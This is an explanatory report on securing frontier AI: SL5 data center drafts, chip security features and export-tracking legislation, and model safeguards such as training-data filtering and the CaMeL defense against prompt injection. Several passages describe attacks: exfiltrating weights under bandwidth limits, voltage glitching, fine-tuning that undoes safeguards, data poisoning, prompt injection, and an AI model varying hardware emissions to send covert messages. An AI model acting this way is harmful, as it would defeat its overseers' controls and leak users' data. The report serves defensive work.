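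A thief could also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. Cutting it to a quarter of its size would reduce the transfer time from 185 days to about 46, but would make the model somewhat worse. A thief who used only a tenth of the permitted traffic, to avoid detection, would need about five years to copy the full file. The limit does little to protect research secrets, because a thief could send out a megabyte of code in eight seconds.

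RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, or ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, how well the limits work and how much they disrupt seem to depend largely on how much output the model has to send.

The limit must be part of the original layout because it works only if it covers every cable out of the enclave. The limit also conflicts with how some companies now train models. One site often can't supply enough power and cooling, so Microsoft, for example, connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables and trains across them in nearly real time. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, and at 1 megabit per second, sending one 2-terabyte update out of an enclave would take half a year.

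Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative example in which sites train separately and exchange updates once a day by courier, but they accept that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule. They have asked for evidence on whether any long-distance link can be safe from a state. A company needs the answer before choosing its sites, because bringing chips back together after spreading them over several cities would be expensive.

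### Shielded buildings

Stray radio signals and patterns in power use can both reveal what a computer is processing. To contain them, the draft borrows from US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling of a protected area must form a continuous barrier with radio shielding, and its power supply must pass through filters. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and wireless devices are banned. People enter through a small vestibule between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind them.

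Racks that process protected models would also need their own shielding to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. One reason is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

Shielding should be built in from the start because a single gap can undermine it, and every pipe, duct and cable must pass through it without leaving one. An owner who adds shielding to a working data center would probably have to shut down whole rooms and rebuild everything that passes through their walls. The site also matters because someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. A remote center therefore needs its own guards.

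Commercial data center operators have had little reason to protect against stray signals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current standards rarely recommend adequate protection except at classified sites.

### Chips, parts and incoming data

The draft also requires security features in the AI chips themselves, such as blocking the rest of the computer from reading their memory. These features take years to develop, and designers must include them before tapeout, when the finished chip design goes to the factory. AI companies therefore have to negotiate with chip makers long before they place an order.

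The plan depends on chip suppliers that the AI companies do not control. Thiergart and colleagues report that current commercial chips fall short in several ways, and they don't know whether suitable ones will be available in time. A company that did everything else early might still have to wait for its supplier.

Other parts need checking before installation, because a component altered in the factory could bypass every later protection. Under the draft, companies would keep an inventory of suppliers, apply the same security terms to subcontractors, and inspect critical hardware, for example with X-rays. They would also test a sample of the AI chips to confirm that the security features work.

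According to a 2025 report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, many of the generators, transformers and other parts that data centers use come from China, which could delay replacements after an attack. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, recommends in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that the US Commerce Department map these supply chains and discourage companies from buying such parts from China.

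Attackers can also work through data, for example by planting text on a website that gives a model a hidden flaw when the model trains on it. The draft therefore requires a physically separate staging area where software screens all outside data and people review suspicious items. Builders need to include this area in their plans, but Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an unsolved research problem and say the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

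### Vetting the staff

Spies can also recruit an employee or get one of their own people hired. The draft divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with stricter checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level could enter a protected area without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. Everyone else, including a chip maker's repair technician, would need one of them as an escort at all times.

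Staff would complete a form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and those at the top level would repeat the screening every 13 months. A company needs to start screening well before the building opens. Hardware fails every day, and if only a few people have the right clearance, broken machines will sit idle until one of those people is available.

Private vetting is limited because companies can't search the records that government investigators use. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict monitoring, and the task force has not decided what would count as equivalent screening for foreign citizens. Its draft describes the system as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leaves open whether that is enough or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. This doubt is serious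 because an SL5 attacker can spend years cultivating a single employee.

### A narrower design and a broader one

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility used only for inference, which means running models that have already been trained. Such a facility avoids some of the hardest problems in the task force's draft, because engineers don't need to run new experiments there or exchange training updates with other sites.

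The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts. Some links between the parts are data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction, so an attacker can't send commands in through an outgoing diode. Diodes don't limit what travels in the permitted direction, so the parts also communicate under fixed rules that engineers have formally verified. This means that a computer-checked mathematical proof shows the rules have the stated properties.

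Such proofs are practical only for simple systems, so the facility would have few features, fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits make it unsuitable for many other uses. RAND says builders could start today with proven technology. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible, but the new proposal covers a much narrower job. The claim is a reasonable engineering judgment, but no one has yet tested it by building and attacking a prototype. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping.

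NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, is written for a broader audience and is less demanding. It divides a data center's computing systems into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and describes the threats to each. For example, an attacker can take over the small processor that lets administrators control a server remotely. Because that processor works independently of the server's operating system, the attacker can then avoid many normal defenses.

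The recommendations include continuously checking every user and device, recording requests to AI models and requiring human approval for critical actions. Guo and Tomlinson also advise designers to include security and ways to verify it from the start, but don't specify shielded walls or a limit on outgoing data. Their draft leaves the building, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to other work. Public comments closed on September 25, 2026.

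| | SL5 draft standard | RAND's secure inference center | NIST's draft SP 800-239 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026 | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Use of the center | Training, research and internal use of models | Running trained models for a few purposes | Training and running models |
| Main attacker | The most capable states | The most capable states | Many kinds, including states |
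| Main measures | Isolated network, weight enclaves, shielding, vetted staff and suppliers | Separate parts, one-way links, verified rules, fixed software | Access checks, monitoring, trusted hardware, human approval |
| Who would have to act | AI companies, their suppliers and perhaps governments | Organizations that build a center for sensitive work | Data center operators |
| Status | Voluntary early draft | Research proposal | Draft guidance, voluntary for private companies |

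*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, links the NIST draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Europe has its own specification, which Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes as covering the platforms that host AI applications, including their models and training data.

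### The price of slower research

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would reduce productivity or make collaboration harder. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the model weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. A researcher who must wait for tests and a signature before running a program in the enclave will try fewer ideas. Interfaces that let staff work with a model without being able to copy it can recover some of the lost time.

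Security can also reduce the use of expensive chips. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that monitoring tools made for ordinary offices may not handle the volume of data in an AI center, and that stopping work to contain an intrusion wastes valuable computing time. If only one company accepts these losses, it may fall behind less careful rivals.

This is why the task force is interested in preparing for SL5 without adopting it immediately. A company could pay for the shielding now and keep its normal working methods until its models became dangerous enough to justify the change. But this works only if the company recognizes the danger at least six months before a state steals the model. Isolation also can't recover a stolen copy.

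In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues for a national effort to reach the highest level. Government help could ease the problems with vetting and reduce the disadvantage to any one company.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, begin the design with the losses that the owner most wants to prevent, rather than with a list of threats and technical controls. This makes trade-offs explicit, such as the one between protecting a system and keeping it available. The building rules in the SL5 draft similarly depend on whether the company is worried only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen research.

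### What companies have in place

Companies keep many details of their security private, partly for good reason, so outsiders can't reliably assign each company a security level. In 2024, RAND's experts generally thought that many organizations already had many of the measures for the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already use the lower-level measures for protecting research secrets.

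The 2025 report that TIME described concluded that neither data centers nor AI companies could prevent a state from stealing model weights. Lisa Thiergart, the SL5 draft's lead author, said in an undated talk titled *Security* that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. A bandwidth limit on the data center would not protect those copies.

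Some of this work is under way. As part of its effort to protect model weights, Anthropic has described a method for processing encrypted data only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. NIST (2026) scheduled presentations for a July 2026 workshop on AI data center security, including on the SL5 draft, on a RAND standard for SL3, and on a framework from NIST's AI center.

IAPS drew on 21 experts and concluded that the data centers under construction were not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states. There is little public evidence that any commercial center now being built will have weight enclaves or full shielding. Microsoft connects its sites with fast links of a kind that the SL5 draft would forbid between enclaves. Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that AI data centers still lacked established security standards, so companies that want to build for SL5 by 2028 will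 probably have to choose their sites and order their chips while the requirements are still in draft.

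## Security functions built into AI chips

AI chips do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. A security function in the chip can protect a model's weights, prove to a customer which software is running, or reveal that someone has smuggled the chip abroad. Some functions protect the chip's owner from outsiders. Others let a government check on the owner, so their designers have to treat the owner as a possible attacker, as designers of benchtop DNA synthesizers must.

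### Why chips are slow to change

A manufacturer can send new software to a chip, but nobody can change its circuits after it leaves the factory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate that a major change to Nvidia's chips takes about three years from design to rollout. Because Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules, the paper gives a range of one to four years for adding a function to all the leading chips.

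A recall of the chips already sold isn't practical. They belong to companies in many countries that earn money from them, and nobody has an address for the smuggled ones. But the installed base loses importance quickly, because companies keep buying newer chips in much larger numbers. Petrie and Aarne use data from the research institute Epoch AI to estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. The total delay is therefore between

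1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years.

If manufacturers started work in January 2027, chips with the new function would replace those without it between late 2030 and late 2034. That is slow for AI but fast compared with the US nuclear stockpile, nearly half of which still lacked the new safety system 22 years after Walske's limits.

### Root of trust and attestation

The other functions depend on a root of trust, which checks the signature on the chip's firmware at startup. Some chips also refuse firmware older than the version recorded in secure memory, so an attacker can't reinstall a version with a known flaw.

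Someone with physical access to the chip may still get past the firmware signature check. In a voltage glitch attack, the attacker disturbs the power supply at the moment the chip checks the signature, and an unprotected chip may then accept altered firmware. Designers can make this attack harder by having the chip repeat the check.

Attestation lets someone verify remotely what a chip is and what software it runs. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and certifies the matching public key. As the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of each program it loads. A customer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprints together and returns them. The customer compares the fingerprints with those of the expected software. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show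 that it is free of flaws.

### Confidential computing

Data center operators can encrypt data in storage and on the network, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. An intruder who controls the server's operating system can then read it. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor that the operating system can't read. An AI company could send encrypted model weights to a rented server and release the key only after checking a signed report from the processor showing that the server is running the right software.

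The same hardware can help an auditor check how a developer trained a model. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, on signed records of the code and data that a developer loads for training. The signatures make a false record hard to produce, but the developer could still train another model with different software and keep no record. This method can therefore verify a developer's claims but not enforce rules.

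When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's early version of confidential computing worked only within a single server, while developers train large models across thousands. Newer products can remove that limit. A more serious problem is that Nvidia did not claim its protection would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The protection may be good enough for a cloud customer who trusts the building's guards but not every administrator, though not against a state that owns the chips or has recruited a technician. Researchers have repeatedly published ways to break trusted hardware, some of which require no physical access.

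Petrie and Aarne think confidential computing may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They doubt it would stop a sophisticated attacker with unlimited access to the machines.

### A sealed module for model weights

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft called for hardware that stores a model's weights and lets people use the model without access to the weights. Banks keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules, which sign transactions on request but never release the keys. A secure weight module would accept a question and return the model's answer, but the weights would never leave it in readable form. Unlike a general-purpose AI chip, it could block every operation except the few needed to run the model.

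The main difficulty is the size of what must be sealed. A cryptographic key fits in a small sealed device, but the weights of a large model fill terabytes and need many hot chips to run. The sealed area might have to include a whole rack, which would still need cooling and repairs. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US security standard for cryptographic hardware. All were much smaller than a rack of AI chips, and it was unclear how well they would resist an attack by a state. A sealed module would also suit research poorly, because researchers often need to examine and change the weights.

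### Checking where a chip is

Location verification tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it immediately. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometers per millisecond.

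Suppose a company says that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark server there receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after querying it. The chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. To make a distant chip appear close, the smuggler would have to extract its signing key and use it on a computer near the server, so the test depends on how well the key is protected.

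A slow response proves much less than a fast one, because internet traffic takes detours that can make a chip in Singapore seem farther away than it is. A smuggled chip might never go online. Regulators would need many landmark servers, as well as investigators to follow up when a chip doesn't respond. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent chips in another country over the internet.

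### Checking what a chip does

Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, to check how people use an AI chip. A small guarantee processor would monitor the chip's work and compare it with agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering.

A treaty could require outside safety tests for any model whose training uses more than a certain number of calculations. Each guarantee processor would count the calculations on its own chip. The processors would combine their counts and sign a certificate if the total was below the limit. The developer could show inspectors this certificate without revealing the model or its training data.

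The certificate is worthless if the owner can feed the guarantee processor false readings. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne therefore favor an "interlock", in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The guarantee processor could also repeat a small part of the chip's work to catch false results. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so repeating the work of one unit would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

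The type of enclosure needed depends on the threat. If inspectors only need to discover cheating, a seal that shows signs of tampering may be enough. If the rules must hold even after a government expels the inspectors, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently before anyone can reach its keys. The guarantees are flexible because the parties can change the rules later, but the processor accepts an update only if enough of the agreed parties approve it.

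Petrie and Aarne also want the system to cost little. They roughly guess that AI companies would see a cost increase of more than 1 or 2 percent as a significant burden in normal circumstances, but might accept 5 percent to satisfy a regulation. One existing prototype relies on detailed measurements of a chip's power use, which are hard to fake without physical changes but reveal less than direct access to the data.

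### Built in or added later

A chip designer can integrate the guarantee processor into the AI chip or its circuit board. Another company can instead make it separately and add it to existing equipment, for example by replacing the network card. Petrie and Aarne compare the two approaches.

| | Integrated | Retrofitted |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | About 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | Shorter, because it can work with existing chips |
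| Access to data | Best, including signals that never leave the chip | Depends on the connection; an attacker may be able to falsify readings |
| Ease of removal | Hard, especially if it is part of the main chip | Easier, unless a secure enclosure prevents it |
| Supply-chain risk | Lower, because the factory makes both parts together | Higher, because someone could divert chips before the part is added |
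| Help from the chip's maker | Essential | Less necessary |

They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, because AI developers may keep using data centers built between 2025 and 2030 for years afterward. Their estimate implied that integrated hardware could not replace older chips by then, which explains their interest in retrofits, even though integrated hardware would be more secure.

New firmware would be faster still. Nvidia's AI chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors for jobs such as managing the chip, and some of these could run a guarantee program. But the chips accept only firmware signed by Nvidia, so the company would have to cooperate, and outside auditors would have trouble checking a program on a proprietary chip.

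Existing security features can also interfere with new ones. In 2025, Nvidia's version of confidential computing kept other companies' devices from reading the AI chip's memory directly. This protects a customer's data, but it would also block a retrofitted guarantee processor that needed to read that memory.

### Designs that rival countries could trust

A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), argues that designs not made for high-stakes international verification would often be too weak for it or lack the right features. Commercial chips have less demanding threat models, and their makers rush to release them before competitors do. Most buyers can't judge a chip's security well enough to demand better. Anderson's panel found the same market problem in the operating systems of its day. Aarne and Petrie still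 expect any international body to begin with an interim standard that uses existing technology.

Countries would also worry about backdoors, secret ways for the designer to get in. Aarne and Petrie note that the NSA is suspected of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. They suggest using open designs such as OpenTitan, a public root-of-trust project, or creating a new design in which every participating country can demand a reason for each choice. If two rival blocs can't agree on a design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. The second processor might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 percent.

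Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they closely examine a random sample of finished devices, the chance that they catch at least one of n altered devices is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the share they examine. If they examine one device in 1,000, they have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered devices, but only a 0.1 percent chance of detecting a single one. A government that wants to train a large model in secret needs many altered chips, so sampling works fairly well against it. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief who wants to extract a model may need only one. Sampling is therefore much better suited to enforcing a treaty than to protecting weights.

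### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the main proposal to require chip security is the far more modest *Chip Security Act* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version. The Senate bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export, using techniques that were feasible on the day the Act became law.

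The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). Representative Huizenga offered another version in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
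| First requirement | Location verification | Any approved mechanism that can reliably show illegal diversion |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Action after the study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate within two more years | Commerce may require them within two more years |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to change how they function | Nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch |
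| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules unduly burden US competitiveness and other conditions are met |

The June amendment defines a chip security mechanism broadly enough to include four options:

- regular on-site audits or inventories
- regular statements from a US-based company or another reliable entity that it can account for all its chips
- location checks through a landmark server, using secure software or firmware
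- other methods that Commerce finds convincing

The "attestations" in the amendment are company statements, not cryptographic attestations. Audits and company statements require no change to a chip, and software or firmware could add location checks to many existing chips. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Companies could therefore largely meet the Act's export conditions by retrofitting existing chips. The conditions would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad, but not to chips that stay in the United States or with their current foreign owners.

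Lawmakers also softened the reporting requirement between March and June. The March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required the final rule to make companies report chips that failed a check. Under the June version, the rule "may include" this requirement.

If the June version became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to propose rules by late September 2027 and put them into effect by the end of that year. Its study of stronger mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028, and Commerce could require them as late as the end of 2030. If a major redesign takes three years, a chip maker that waited for the study's results could not finish new hardware by then.

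The Act came close to passing in December 2026. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it and two other chip export bills in the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. The negotiated defense bill came out on December 8 with all three measures, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to consider it the next day, before final votes in both chambers. The Act was therefore not yet law on December 9, and the negotiators were free to change the June wording.

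### Objections and replies

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to exploit in chips everywhere. He pointed to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government proposal for encrypted telephones whose keys investigators could obtain. Civil liberties groups opposed it as a surveillance tool, and in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access.

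The comparison is less apt for the June version of the Act. A location check can show Commerce where a chip is without giving anyone the power to switch it off, and the amendment does not direct Commerce to require any feature that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Some risk remains because any code that answers outside requests may contain flaws. Commerce could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, which would be useful to spies as well as investigators. The amendment directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms.

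A more serious objection to flexHEGs is that whoever approves the updates could restrict other people's chips. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring several parties to approve each update and letting outsiders inspect the design. But Aarne and Petrie accept that a bloc designing the guarantee processors for another might hide a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster disagreed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a sponsor of the bill and Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its later actions support him. Faisal reports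 that Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies specializing in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. This suggests that tracking is feasible for cooperative customers, though it doesn't show that the software would defeat a determined smuggler.

Opponents also fear that foreign customers will avoid chips that send information to the US government. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip and cited American proposals to track chips. A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China should be able to buy older generations of chips so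 that it remains dependent on American technology, according to Techkoll.

Supporters reply that tracking could increase foreign sales, because the government could relax its export rules if it knew where the chips were. Both versions of the Act ask Commerce to recommend such changes. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argues that the Act would make existing export controls more effective. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

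Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, criticizes the Act for doing too little. Rehman wants chips inspected at random times, as in nuclear inspections, because the owner of a smuggled or misused chip could move it before a scheduled visit. Rehman would also make Commerce's record of chips compulsory, since a later AI treaty might need it.

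## Safeguards built into AI models and agents

Secure data centers and chips can keep a model's weights from thieves, but they don't limit what the model does for its ordinary users. A model might explain how to make a virus more dangerous, or it might email private files to a stranger because a web page contained an instruction to do so. Developers can guard against these failures while building the model and the software around it, or they can try to correct the model once it is finished.

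### What there is to design

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, whereas a large language model learns its behavior through training. A training program gives the model a huge amount of text, has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the model's weights whenever the prediction is poor. What the model learns is spread across these weights, which are billions of numbers that engineers can't read as they would read code.

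The developer can choose the training data, which largely determines what facts the model knows, and the training method, which determines what behavior earns a reward. The developer also designs the software around the model, which determines whether the model can only display text or can also take damaging actions, such as deleting files or misusing an email or bank account.

Most safeguards in use were added after these choices. In refusal training, the developer takes a model that already has a dangerous ability and trains it to refuse requests to use that ability. An output filter is a separate program that reads the model's answers and blocks those that look harmful. A filter is also software around the model, so the line between design and retrofit isn't perfectly sharp. A useful test is whether the protection holds when the model writes something it shouldn't. A filter works only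 if it recognizes the bad answer, while a model without email access can't send an email no matter what it writes.

Safeguards added later work reasonably well for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because one update protects every user. They work badly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and for models whose weights have been stolen. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the filter and can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, each a single adjustment of the weights, could consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques. One explanation, from earlier research cited in the paper, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that the model still has.

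### Leaving dangerous material out

O'Brien and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether a model that had never learned dangerous facts would be harder to corrupt. They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology that tends to go with more dangerous knowledge, rather than real weapons information.

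They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They used the full collection of text for one model and filtered versions for the others, repeating some of the filtered documents so that every model had the same amount of training.

The full filter had two stages. A simple search looked for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, stayed in. A small language model, trained on examples that included some labeled by experts, then screened the rest. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the main model. A stricter version omitted the second stage and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which removed more harmless science.

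The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that hid the list of possible answers. Their abilities outside biology did not appear to decline. The researchers also tried a retrofit called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of a forbidden topic. It worked slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon unintentionally made it ineffective. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores on the forbidden topic.

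Filtering also held up against deliberate tampering. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the excluded kind of biology, more than ten times as much as the retrofits could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not a large amount in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra expense. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the bigger obstacle. The makers of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on their data and tests, and collecting truly dangerous information would require rarer expertise. That would hinder a small group of criminals much more than a state with its own weapons scientists.

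Filtering is weakest when someone puts the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still understand what they read. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such material, so combining it with filtering gave broader protection than either method alone. But none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

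This weakness matters less if the information is easy to find, because a person who can search for it gains little from having a model repeat it. A company that runs the model on its own servers could even benefit from the weakness by giving only trusted biologists access to a database of the excluded material.

The experiment leaves some doubt about larger models. The models tested had 6.9 billion weights, which was small by 2025 standards, and a much larger model might work out missing facts from related ones. They also handled only text and had no training as assistants. Multiple-choice tests are also a weak measure of dangerous ability. On the original WMDP-Bio test, a program that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46 percent, so the researchers removed the questions that were easiest to guess.

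Filtering also seems to suit facts better than behavior. In other studies, removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, while rudeness or a willingness to help with anything doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Their attempt to also teach the model false biology failed, often raising the filtered models' scores on the forbidden topic, perhaps because the fake documents still taught them how to guess.

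### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI tried a related measure on a far larger model in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro as fears grew that increasingly autonomous AI could accelerate hacking. British and American government institutes found that the safeguards on its predecessor, the open-weight Kimi K3, did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

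Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before it released the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent, so the removal canceled only about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next:

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) = 9.5 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 0.17.

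This result doesn't contradict "Deep Ignorance", because Moonshot seems to have intervened at a different stage of training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The base model would already have learned a great deal about computer security. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so removing everything useful to an attacker would leave a poor programming assistant. Further training, or information supplied to the model, has sometimes partly restored abilities that developers had excluded.

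According to Maier, Moonshot promised to publish the weights by November 4. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer make anyone install a better safeguard, much as a manufacturer loses control of a DNA synthesizer that can't receive updates. Any protection that has to reach every copy must therefore be in place before the weights are released.

### Why models mix up instructions and data

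An AI agent is a model that can carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Agents have to read text from strangers. In prompt injection, some of that text contains an instruction, which the agent follows as if it came from the user.

This happens because the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach a language model as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where each part begins, but the labels are also tokens, and the model has only learned from examples to give some parts more weight than others. No separate mechanism makes it treat a passage purely as information. Developers can't simply train it to ignore every instruction in a document, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads.

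Conventional software had a similar problem with databases, where text that a visitor typed into a form could become part of a command. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text through separate channels, so the database never interprets the text as a command. An ordinary language model receives its instructions and all other text through a single channel.

Prompt injection also resembles the weakness in GCOS III, since the attacker borrows the agent's authority over the user's files.

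Developers can train models to resist injected instructions, and they can filter or label outside text before the model reads it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that these defenses generally depend on learned behavior and so give no firm guarantee. A structural defense has to work even if an injected instruction fools the model.

### CaMeL

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an AI agent's work between a model that plans but never reads untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into a working system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning".

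Suppose a user asks an agent to find the time of a dental appointment in an email and add it to a calendar. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program: search the mailbox, extract the date and time, create a calendar entry.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code and not an AI model, runs the program.
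3. When the program needs the date and time, the interpreter gives the email to the reading model and stores its answer as a value. The planning model never sees that answer.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before using a tool, it checks the tags against a policy.

An instruction hidden in the email could make the calendar entry wrong, but it couldn't forward the user's mail, because the program has no step that does so. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models may not stop an attacker from changing the data used in a legitimate action, such as the address on an email the user did want to send. The policy check guards against this because it can block private data from being sent to anyone without permission to read it.

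CaMeL's interpreter does much of what Anderson's reference monitor was meant to do for an operating system, but for an agent. It is much smaller than the models, all their tool calls pass through it, and engineers can inspect its code. CaMeL works with existing models, but using it is a design decision for the agent, because adding it to a finished agent requires rebuilding the way the agent plans its work.

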